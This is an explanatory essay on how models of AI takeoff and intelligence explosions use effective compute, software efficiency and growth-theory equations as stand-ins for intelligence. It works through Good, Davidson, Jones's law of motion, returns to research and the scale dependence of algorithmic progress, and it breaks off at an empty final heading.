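# Effective compute and software efficiency as stand-ins for intelligence in models of AI takeoff

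## The intelligence explosion argument and the quantities models use instead of intelligence

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. Writers on the subject call the resulting period of fast progress an AI takeoff, and many use recursive self-improvement more broadly for any feedback from AI into AI research, fast or slow. Mild cases of this feedback already exist. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) mentions AI that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. Nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion, so people have had to use arguments and models to study whether one could happen and how quickly.

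The intelligence explosion argument was about intelligence, but most later models use the amount of computation and the efficiency of the software that uses it.

### Good's argument in steps

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His argument for the explosion takes only three sentences. In steps it runs:

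1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

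Good does not state step 4, but Ord points out that the argument depends on it. In Ord's version, a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. Step 3 is also incomplete. A machine that designs better than any human can improve on human designs, but it does not follow that it can improve on itself. But if humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine is itself a human design, so a better designer should be able to improve on it.

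The definition in step 1 does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, because a machine that beats every human at every intellectual activity is ahead however the activities are weighted. The word "better" in step 3 does assume a single quantity. Suppose the second machine is stronger than the first at mathematics but weaker at planning experiments. Whether it is better depends on how much each ability counts, and whether it can design a good third machine depends on which abilities machine design uses. For the chain to continue, "better" has to mean the same thing for each new machine and include skill at designing machines. For the chain to leave human intelligence as a whole behind, as Good says it will, the other abilities have to rise along with design skill.

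Good's argument treats intelligence as a *self-applicable scalar*. A *scalar* is a quantity given by one number, so that any two cases can be ranked on it. Height is a scalar, but athletic ability is not unless someone decides how to weigh sprint times against long jump distances. A scalar is *self-applicable* if increasing it in a system raises that system's ability to build systems with more of it. The precision of a lathe is a fair example, because a more precise lathe cuts truer screws and spindles, which a workshop can use to build an even more precise lathe. The loudness of a trumpet is a scalar but is not self-applicable, because a louder trumpet doesn't help anyone make louder trumpets.

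Self-application does not guarantee an explosion. Each lathe may improve on the last by less, and the sequence may settle at a limit set by the metal. The outcome depends on how large the successive gains are and how long each one takes. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff put numbers on this in 1985, in a toy model that Ord retells. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. Suppose that AI takes over the labour behind those doublings, and that the next doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and speed becomes infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. Ord notes that this could not literally happen, because later doublings have needed more labour and capital, new chips take time to manufacture, and physics sets limits. Like later modellers, Solomonoff replaced intelligence with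 a measurable quantity that can be used to increase itself, in his case computing speed. The intelligence of his AI researchers stays constant.

### Why the models leave intelligence out

A takeoff model is a set of equations used to estimate how quickly AI would pass from one level of capability to a much higher one. For example, Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, asks how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. In such models, the speed of progress depends on the level already reached, so the level has to be a number, and doubling that number has to mean something.

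According to Ord, intelligence fails this requirement for two reasons. First, people who agree that intelligence is real still disagree about what it is. AI researchers mostly measure success rates on sets of tasks, whereas François Chollet, a critic of that practice, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities, a ratio of capability to inputs such as data and computation. Second, even if people agreed on a definition, someone would have to weight the different abilities to get a single ranking.

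The other failure, which Ord thinks fewer people have noticed, is that even a ranking everyone agreed on would not show how far apart the systems are. In chess, for example, a player's Elo rating is, apart from some constants, the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies those odds by ten. A chess program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly by its rating and exponentially by its odds against a fixed opponent, and nothing about chess makes either description the right one. This is a serious problem for takeoff models, which are often used to study whether progress speeds up or slows down, because the answer can change with the scale.

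Davidson ran into the same difficulty in practice. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of his study, he says he would like a quantity for the collective capabilities of all AI systems across all cognitive tasks, but knows of none that can be measured straightforwardly. He instead uses the share of tasks that AI can perform, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, and concedes that this is mostly not measurable today either.

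Compute, the quantity of computation, is much easier to measure than intelligence because it has a natural unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetical step on numbers stored in a standard format. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, says the approach is attractive because it replaces a vague question about when AI will transform the world with a concrete measure. Software efficiency is harder to measure because it has to be estimated, usually by holding performance on some test fixed and measuring how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. This calculation still depends on performance, but because performance is only held fixed, the model doesn't need a unit for it.

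### From brain comparisons to effective compute

Forecasters also used computation to predict when human-level AI would arrive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) begins its history of such forecasts with Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and predicted human-level AI for the time when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040.

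In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra moved the comparison from running a brain-like system to training one. (TAI stands for transformative AI, roughly AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.) In the hypotheses to which she gave most weight, such a system would run on about 10^16 FLOP per second of its own subjective time, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She used that figure to estimate how many adjustable parameters the system would have, and the parameter count to estimate how much training data it would need. With 2020 methods, the median training requirement was between 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending mostly on whether the system could learn from examples that take seconds of thought or would need examples that take months or years. She modeled software progress as a reduction in this requirement, which is equivalent to an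 increase in the compute available.

Cotra's forecast leaves out the help that earlier AI systems could give in developing later ones. Davidson added this. He kept her distribution for the training requirement but let AI systems below human level do part of the research on software and chips, and add to the economic output that pays for that research. His median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks is 2043, compared with 2053 from Cotra's framework. Other changes, such as larger training budgets, contribute to the difference, but he estimates that the help from earlier AI systems alone accounts for about six years.

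Davidson also traces his model back to Good. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* had recast Good's argument as a question about growth rates when a system reinvests its cognitive abilities in improving them. Davidson describes his model as that essay with quantitative predictions added, but in his model the quantity reinvested is effective compute. More recently, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has brought back something closer to an ability, called research taste, which is the AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

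### Three kinds of compute and one loop

Takeoff models distinguish three uses of an AI company's chips. *Training compute* is the computation used to train a model. *Inference compute*, which Davidson calls runtime compute, is used to run a model after training, including any copies of it that do research. *Experiment compute* is used to test research ideas, for instance by training many small models to see whether a new method works. It doesn't include the final training run of a product.

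Davidson's best guess is that with 2020 methods it would take 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and 10^16 FLOP per second to run one copy at human speed. If the training run lasted four months, or about 10^7 seconds, the chips used for it could perform 10^29 FLOP per second, enough to run 10^13 copies. Davidson also arrives at roughly ten trillion copies, and compares this with the tens of thousands of people who work on the software of leading AI systems. Running more copies does not add compute for experiments, because all the copies share one stock of chips. His model therefore allows a shortage of experiment compute to hold back software progress however much AI labour is available.

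In the basic loop, greater software efficiency raises effective compute because the same chips can do more. More effective compute raises research output, which in turn raises software efficiency. In Davidson's model, research output also improves hardware, and AI adds to the economic output that pays for more chips, but the software loop could run fastest because it doesn't require building factories.

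A small example shows how the loop can speed up or stall. Suppose a fixed stock of chips can run a thousand AI researchers, each as good as a human one, and that in a year they find ways to run the same AI on half the compute. The chips now support two thousand researchers. If the next halving needs the same amount of work as the last, it takes six months, and the one after that three. If each halving needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes a year and a half and the loop slows down. The dividing line is a doubling of the work each time. (All this assumes that two thousand researchers get twice as much done as one thousand, and that experiment compute does not run short.)

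No researcher in this example becomes any cleverer. Ord makes this point about recent models with the same structure. He says they describe an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a labour explosion, and that an actual model of an intelligence explosion is still missing. He regards them as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. When software progress goes into training instead, the next model may be a better researcher, so the arrow from effective compute to research output also has to account for the quality of the researchers. The first premise in the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* is that the effective compute used to train an AI determines how capable it is. The first arrow of the loop is nearly true by definition, and the third can draw on records of how much research past improvements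 took. The middle arrow, from effective compute to research output, requires converting an amount of computation into an amount of useful thought.

These models may have dropped the assumption of a self-applicable scalar, weakened it, or moved it to the link from effective compute to research output. Ord comes closest to saying that it has been dropped, at least from models that hold AI researchers at human level and track only efficiency, an approach he says "sidesteps" the measurement of intelligence. The assumption may instead be weaker, because the loop needs only research output to rise with effective compute, whatever happens to the rest of what people call intelligence. Or it may have moved, because if effective compute determines capability, according to the slides, then one number still ranks AI systems, and systems with a higher number are still better able to increase it.

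## The technology level in growth theory

In takeoff models, A usually stands for the level of AI technology. Economists had long used the same letter for the level of technology in a whole economy, and most takeoff models also take their equation for the effect of research on A from economics. Economists were trying to explain why output per worker keeps rising.

### A as a residual

In 1957 the American economist Robert Solow published a method for splitting economic growth into its sources. Output Y depends on capital K (machines and buildings) and labour L:

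Y = A · F(K, L)

The production function F gives the output for any combination of inputs, and A multiplies that output. If A doubles, the same workers and machines produce twice as much. Nobody can observe A directly, so Solow worked out its growth by subtraction. Suppose output grows by 4% a year, capital by 6% and labour by 1.5%, and the owners of capital receive a third of all income. Capital then accounts for 6 × ⅓ = 2 percentage points of the growth, and labour for 1.5 × ⅔ = 1 percentage point. The remaining percentage point is the growth of A, which economists call the Solow residual.

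The residual includes better technology and everything else the subtraction leaves over, such as errors in measuring the inputs. It isolates a shift in the production function only if markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Under those conditions, a change in demand for an industry's product should not change the residual. According to *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual*, it does in a great many industries, apparently mainly because of increasing returns and market power. When a factory with increasing returns receives more orders, its output per unit of input rises, and the subtraction counts this as technical progress even though the factory's technology has not changed.

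The method also yields only growth rates. To express A as a level, economists set it to 1 or 100 in a base year and apply the growth rates from there. As *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* recounts, Solow knew that research might drive technical change, but he took the growth rate of A as given in his model.

### A as a stock of ideas

Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), brought the growth of A inside the model, as the result of deliberate investment by firms seeking profit. In his account technology consists of designs. Any number of people can use a design at once, and its owner can stop only some of them from using it. A is the number of designs that exist. With R researchers at work, it grows according to

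dA/dt = δ · R · A

where dA/dt is the speed at which A changes and δ is a constant for the productivity of researchers. A appears on the right because researchers learn from existing designs. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ·R, so an economy that doubles its researchers doubles its growth rate.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this prediction conflicts with the record of the industrialised countries, and proposed a modified law of motion. In the notation that the AI literature now uses, it is

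dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponents are elasticities, which give the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. A 1% increase in research effort therefore raises the speed of progress by λ%. Jones's λ is at most 1 because people who work on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to go twice as fast. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The growth rate of A is now δ·R^λ·A^(−β), which falls as A rises if the number of researchers is constant, and with β = 1 the growth rate halves each time A doubles. Romer's equation is the special case λ = 1, β = 0.

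For A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ has to grow at the same rate as A^β. The growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of R, so in the long run it depends on how fast the research workforce grows, and ultimately on population growth.

The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found that research productivity, the growth obtained per unit of research effort, has fallen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the claim that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires ever more research. In Jones's equation, research productivity is the growth rate divided by R, or δ·R^(λ−1)·A^(−β). It falls when A rises if β is positive, but also when R rises if λ is below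 1. A record of steady growth is therefore enough to calculate the ratio λ/β, but not λ and β separately. If a technology doubles every two years while research effort doubles every two and a half, λ/β is 2.5/2 = 1.25.

### When research labour grows with technology

In Jones's equation, better technology helps researchers but does not add to their number. Models of an AI takeoff add that step. Suppose AI does all the research and A measures how cheaply an AI researcher runs. A fixed stock of chips can then run a number of researchers proportional to A, so R = k·A for some constant k. Substituting this into the law of motion gives

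dA/dt = δ · (k·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything except A is constant, so the growth rate rises with A if and only if λ is greater than β. Doubling A doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. In the literature, this condition is r > 1, where r = λ/β is the *returns to research*, the number of doublings of A obtained per doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.25, doubling cumulative research effort yields 1.25 doublings of A, and so 1.25 doublings of the workforce for the next round. If r is 0.8, the workforce grows too little in each round to keep the growth rate from falling.

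Two cases show how much this matters. In both, λ = 1 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 87% as long | 19% longer |
| Fifth doubling | 0.57 years | 2.0 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 4.8 years |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 24.6 years |
| All doublings together | 7.7 years | no limit |

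Each doubling time is 2^(β−λ) times the previous one. This ratio is 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87 in the first case and 2^(0.25) ≈ 1.19 in the second. In the first case, the doubling times shrink and, as in Solomonoff's toy model, have a finite sum, so A reaches infinity in the equation after 1/(1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years.

Growth in A slows in the second case, but the feedback still has a large effect. With β = 1.25 and a fixed workforce, each doubling of A would take 2.4 times as long as the last, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take about 4,200 years. If the number of researchers grows with A, the same increase takes 25 years, even though an r below 1 rules out sustained acceleration.

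The same threshold appears in several notations. Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. In the first case his r is 1.2 and the ratio λ/β is 1.25, although both definitions put the threshold at 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses φ for 1 − β, so the condition becomes φ + λ > 1, provided that AI labour can substitute for compute in research.

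### Changing the scale of A

Solow's A is a residual, whereas Romer's is a count of designs and so depends on what counts as one design. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a random version of the AI feedback loop in which ideas arrive one at a time and each multiplies A by a fixed factor. They state that what counts as one idea is a modelling choice, and the choice affects the timing. With the same initial growth rate, the first doubling of A takes 4 months on average if each idea raises A by 1%, and 15 months if each idea multiplies A by ten, because then A doesn't grow until the first idea arrives.

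Economists also use versions of A that are powers of one another. In Solow's formula, A multiplies the combined contribution of capital and labour. In the textbook version of Romer's model, it multiplies only labour, and output is K^α·(A·L)^(1−α). With a capital share α of one third, the two formulas describe the same economy when Solow's A equals Romer's A raised to the power ⅔.

Suppose B = A^p for some positive power p. By the chain rule, dB/dt = p·A^(p−1)·dA/dt, and substituting Jones's equation gives

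dB/dt = p·δ · R^λ · B^(1−β/p)

The law keeps the same form, with β/p in place of β. Since λ is unchanged, λ/β becomes p times as large. In the slowing case above, λ/β was 0.8. If we measure technology by the square of A, β drops from 1.25 to 0.625 and λ/β rises to 1.6, which looks explosive although nothing about the research has changed.

If research labour R is proportional to A, it is proportional to the square root of B, not to B itself. Doubling B therefore raises research labour by only 41%, and the loop slows down exactly as before. The condition for accelerating growth has to include how research labour responds to the technology level. If R is proportional to A^η, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λη−β), so growth accelerates when λη > β. Switching to B divides both η and β by p, which cancels, so the choice of measure doesn't affect whether growth accelerates.

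Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, keeps η in the equations for this reason. The technology level, A, "has no natural units", and data can determine only combinations such as λη/β. This ratio is the number of doublings of AI research labour that one doubling of cumulative research brings, and it does not depend on A's unit. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition, λη/β > 1, by adding elasticities. The direct effect of A on further progress is 1 − β, the effect through more capable AI is λη, and progress accelerates when the two sum to more than 1.

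Taking the logarithm of A can turn a rising growth rate into a falling one, whereas raising A to a power only multiplies the growth rate by a constant and so never changes whether it is rising. If B is the natural logarithm of A, exponential growth in A is linear growth in B, just as exponential growth in the odds of winning at chess is linear growth in Elo rating.

The logarithm also changes the result of the usual test for acceleration, which is whether a 1% higher level goes with more than 1% faster improvement. In the explosive case with λ − β = 0.2, starting from A = 1, the process always passes on the original scale, where the elasticity is 1.2. On the logarithmic scale the elasticity is 0.2·B, so the process fails until B exceeds 5, when A has grown about 150-fold, or a little over seven doublings.

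### Acceleration without a singularity

In the worked example with r = 1.25, growth accelerated and had a finite end date. Ord argues that the two occurred together because of the functional form. He calls growth super-exponential if it eventually outpaces every exponential, and singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date. He suggests reading a singularity as a date before which something outside the model must take over. When the speed of progress is a power of A, any exponent above 1 gives both kinds of growth. Under a general rule dA/dt = f(A), growth can be super-exponential without being singular.

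If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to rise from its starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A), and growth is singular if that integral is finite. The integral is finite for f(A) = A^1.2 but infinite for f(A) = A·log(A). In the second case, A grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but finite at every date. Ord thinks this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of A, because researchers learn a little from each other. He concedes that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in continuous models, and that duplicated work or ideas getting harder to find could easily move a process out of it.

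The zone becomes much wider once each trip around the feedback loop takes time. Ord calls the length of a trip the *generation time*, for example the months needed to design and train the next model. If it never drops below some positive minimum, only finitely many improvements can occur before any given date, each of them finite, so A stays finite. A singularity requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to converge. In one of Ord's examples, the nth trip takes 1/n of a year. The sum diverges, so there is no singularity even if every trip multiplies A by 2^A. In another, the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 of a year. The sum converges, and a singularity occurs even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

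Li and colleagues reach a compatible result by adding a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. Any delay, however short, prevents A from reaching infinity in finite time. In the long run, log A is instead multiplied by about r over each delay period. With r = 1.25, the total number of doublings would eventually grow by about a quarter per delay period, which is still extremely fast. The condition for acceleration in their model is still that r is above 1.

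Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a floor. He sketches a course in which growth speeds up as AI shortens the loop, settles into a faster exponential once the loop reaches its minimum length, and finally slows as A approaches a ceiling. A measured r above 1 would be consistent with the early part of this course. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or exclude a singularity, because the integral depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. Li and colleagues open their paper with an example of a good fit that misled. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola, the curve that r above 1 produces, to two thousand years of world population, and dated the singularity to 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed over the following decades.

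Ord claims that whether growth counts as super-exponential often depends on the scale used to measure it, while whether it is singular depends on the scale much less. The mathematics supports this, since if A reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm, and so does any other measure that grows without bound whenever A does. His exception is a measure with an upper limit. For example, the average time a system works before making an error can go to infinity on the date when its success rate reaches 100%. Ord suspects that effective compute may be like average time before an error, able to grow without limit while some abilities stay below human level.

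This invariance helps forecasters only a little, because it applies to the claim that is hardest to satisfy given generation times, and no finite record can establish that claim. Forecasters mostly want to know whether progress will speed up over the next several doublings, and the answer can depend on the scale used to measure progress.

### What the AI models inherit

Most AI models in this tradition represent the state of technology with a single number, A. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that A should in principle cover both efficiency, doing the same tasks with less compute, and capability, doing tasks that earlier systems could not do. They call it frustratingly unclear how A should trade one against the other. Tadepalli separates the two and gives each its own elasticity, but a single A still determines both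 at any moment.

For AI, researchers can at least measure A instead of treating it as a leftover. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one such measure, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has since fallen by a factor of 700. That factor is a ratio between two amounts of compute, so it doesn't depend on the unit, although it does depend on the capability level and the task.

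The second inherited assumption is R = k·A, which did not come from Jones. The condition r > 1 is valid only if A is measured on the scale this equation sets, where doubling A doubles research labour. Chan and colleagues consider two readings of A. If A is the efficiency of running AI, proportionality is close to true by definition. If A is the efficiency of training, doubling it yields a more capable system instead of more copies, and they call the assumption that this equals twice as many researchers "potentially questionable".

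They also note that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency. These estimates measure how fast progress gets harder on the training scale, but they assume that efficiency and research labour rise in proportion, which is secure only on the other scale. If the estimate is 1.25, the loop accelerates only if a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to more than 0.8 doublings of research labour, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If it is equivalent to 0.75 doublings, the product is 0.94 and progress slows. Historical data on training efficiency and research effort can supply the 1.25, but the other factor has to come from a separate measurement of what a better-trained model contributes to research.

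## What effective compute measures

Software efficiency compares how much compute two methods need to reach the same level of performance, such as a certain accuracy at labelling photographs. If a reference method needs C_ref FLOP of training and a new method needs C_new, the software efficiency of the new method is

A = C_ref / C_new

A method that needs a quarter of the compute has an A of 4. Multiplying the physical compute C of a training run by A gives its effective compute:

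E = C × A

If a training run uses 100 units of compute and its software efficiency A is 4, then its effective compute E is 400, because the reference method would need 400 units to do as well. Effective compute is therefore measured in units of the reference method's compute, much as prices can be measured in 2020 dollars. Software efficiency can be defined the same way for inference, but most estimates are for training.

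### The AlexNet measurement

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early estimate of both quantities. Their *yardstick*, the performance measure they held fixed, was the accuracy of AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet is a 2012 network whose success at classifying photographs set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. The correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of photographs. For each of a series of later designs, the researchers multiplied the FLOP per photograph by the number of photographs the network had to process before it matched AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half as much compute. From 2012 to 2019, efficiency doubled every 16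 months.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" holds performance fixed because gains in accuracy are hard to compare. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. The measured efficiency gain still depends on the details of the comparison. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes and spent the other 28 on the last 0.3 points. If training had stopped at 62 passes, the efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

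Hernandez and Brown estimated effective compute by multiplying two trends. The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency of training a model to AlexNet's level grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million times. By their definition, this is how much more compute it would take to reach 2018 results by scaling up 2012 models with more parameters and data but no new ideas.

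The factor of 25 comes from training runs just long enough to match AlexNet, and the factor of 300,000 from the largest runs of 2018. Multiplying them is meaningful only if the better methods would also have reduced the compute needed for the largest runs by a factor of 25. Hernandez and Brown, who call this part of their work speculative, had some evidence that scale did not matter much. When they raised the target to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, efficiency doubled every 17 months, compared with every 16 months for the AlexNet target.

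### One multiplier at every scale

Effective compute is well defined only if performance depends on compute C and software efficiency A solely through their product. This condition is a form of *separability*, because it lets us separate the contributions of software and compute. A method that is four times as efficient then has the same effect as four times as many chips, for a run of any size. On a graph of error against compute with a logarithmic compute axis, the more efficient method shifts the whole curve left by the same distance.

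Real methods need not behave this way. Suppose the error of an old method falls as C^(−0.10), so that ten times the compute cuts the error by about a fifth. One possible improvement has an error of (10C)^(−0.10), so it behaves as if it always had ten times the compute. Another has an error of C^(−0.12). To match it, the old method needs compute C_old such that C_old^(−0.10) = C^(−0.12), so C_old = C^1.2. The multiplier is C^1.2 / C = C^0.2.

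| Compute used by the new method | Multiplier if its error is (10C)^(−0.10) | Multiplier if its error is C^(−0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10^10 | 10 | 100 |
| 10^15 | 10 | 1,000 |

A comparison at 10^5 units alone would not distinguish the two improvements. The method with the steeper curve has no single A.

It also becomes unclear how much progress to credit to software. Suppose a lab moves from the old method at 10^5 units of physical compute to the steeper method at 10^10. In the old method's units, its effective compute rises 10^7-fold, from 10^5 to 10^12. Physical compute grew 10^5-fold, which leaves a factor of 100 for software. But if the lab had switched methods before adding chips, the switch would have raised its effective compute only tenfold. The other factor of ten arises because the steeper method makes better use of the added chips.

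The lab can still convert every run into the old method's units, and the conversion ranks runs in the order of their errors. But how far apart the runs are depends on the reference method. In the steeper method's units, the same lab starts at about 10^4.2 and ends at 10^10, so its effective compute grows less than 10^6-fold. The old method's measure is the steeper method's measure raised to the power 1.2. This kind of rescaling changes λ/β in Jones's equation without changing anything about the research.

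Hernandez and Brown's training curves include a rough example. VGG-11, a network from 2014, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach every accuracy that AlexNet reached, but it ended up more accurate. Measured by the compute needed to match AlexNet, VGG-11 is less efficient. The two networks' compute can't be compared at VGG-11's final accuracy, because AlexNet never reached it (although a larger version might have).

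### How much of past progress depended on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the single multiplier with a function of compute and tried to measure that function for language models. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped its components one at a time for alternatives, including older ones, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. No single component halved the compute needed. Going from the LSTM, the leading network type before the Transformer arrived in 2017, to a modern Transformer cut it by a factor of 7.9. Adding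 published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better training data, brings the total to about 76, which is still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law in compute C to the loss, after subtracting the part that no model can remove. The remaining loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers. Since 0.093/0.067 is about 1.39, the Transformer's multiplier grows roughly as C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in its compute. The multiplier was 7.9 at the loss level of the small tests and 29 at a lower loss that takes more compute to reach. At 2017 compute levels, the fits give a multiplier of about 77.

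In the study's extrapolation, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a 2023 training budget. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text adds a factor of 3.7. This gain also depends on scale, since the older rule works about as well at the small scales where its inventors tested it. Improvements that are worth the same at every scale add a factor of 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate the study was meant to explain.

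The extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also found little published work on how best to scale LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every variant they tried. So the evidence that the multiplier depends on scale is much stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

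Scale dependence also makes the rate of progress depend on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The models differ only in training compute, which grows at the historical rate. Even though the method never changes, software efficiency in this series grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the gain over them is a constant factor of two.

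The 0% depends on their assumption that mixture of experts gives a twofold gain at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found larger gains, one 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain rises with compute.

### A feedback loop with fixed compute

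A *software intelligence explosion* is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that comes from software alone, with physical compute and human researchers held fixed. Forecasters estimate its strength from historical growth in software efficiency, A. If a method's benefit depends on the scale of training, part of that growth came from new methods and part from existing methods working better as training runs got larger. When compute is fixed, only new methods can add to A.

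Whether software efficiency is measured at the compute frontier or at a smaller scale could decide whether r, the returns to research, is above 1. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software efficiency rose 3,360-fold at the frontier between 2012 and 2023, or 11.7 doublings. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, they think the gain may have been only 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. The same research effort produced both gains, so r at the small scale is about 37% of r at the frontier. An r of 1.25 at the frontier would therefore correspond to 0.46 at the small scale.

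But a loop in a large AI company would use far more than 10^16 FLOP per training run. By the same extrapolation, a lab that had 2023's compute all along would have gained the full factor of 3,360, most of it in one jump with the Transformer. So a loop at a high fixed level of compute might advance very quickly if there is another advance as large as the Transformer to find, and slowly otherwise. Forethought also concludes that scale dependence can count for or against a software intelligence explosion. It lowers estimates of past progress at fixed compute, but it also makes past progress a weaker guide to the future, because each new level of compute may allow methods unlike the earlier ones.

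Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme example to show how a loop could stall. Let performance be

P = min(A, C) × C

where min(A, C) is the smaller of the two. Better software helps until A reaches C and then does nothing. With C fixed at 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 raises P from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and no further software progress has any effect. If A had stayed below C throughout the past, a forecaster who divided P by C each year would have recorded A correctly and seen no sign of the ceiling.

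They also give a reason why real progress might not hit such a ceiling. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had no reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. The historical record cannot show whether the AI researchers would succeed, because compute grew throughout it.

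Fixed compute also makes scale-dependent methods harder to discover. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts past improvements to language models into those that depend on compute and those that don't. In its tests on a small model, the compute-dependent ones either had no effect or slightly lowered performance. A researcher who could run only small experiments would probably have rejected them. More AI researchers sharing the same chips would have the same problem, unless they ran fewer, larger experiments or learned to predict large-scale results from small experiments.

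### Effective compute as a local approximation

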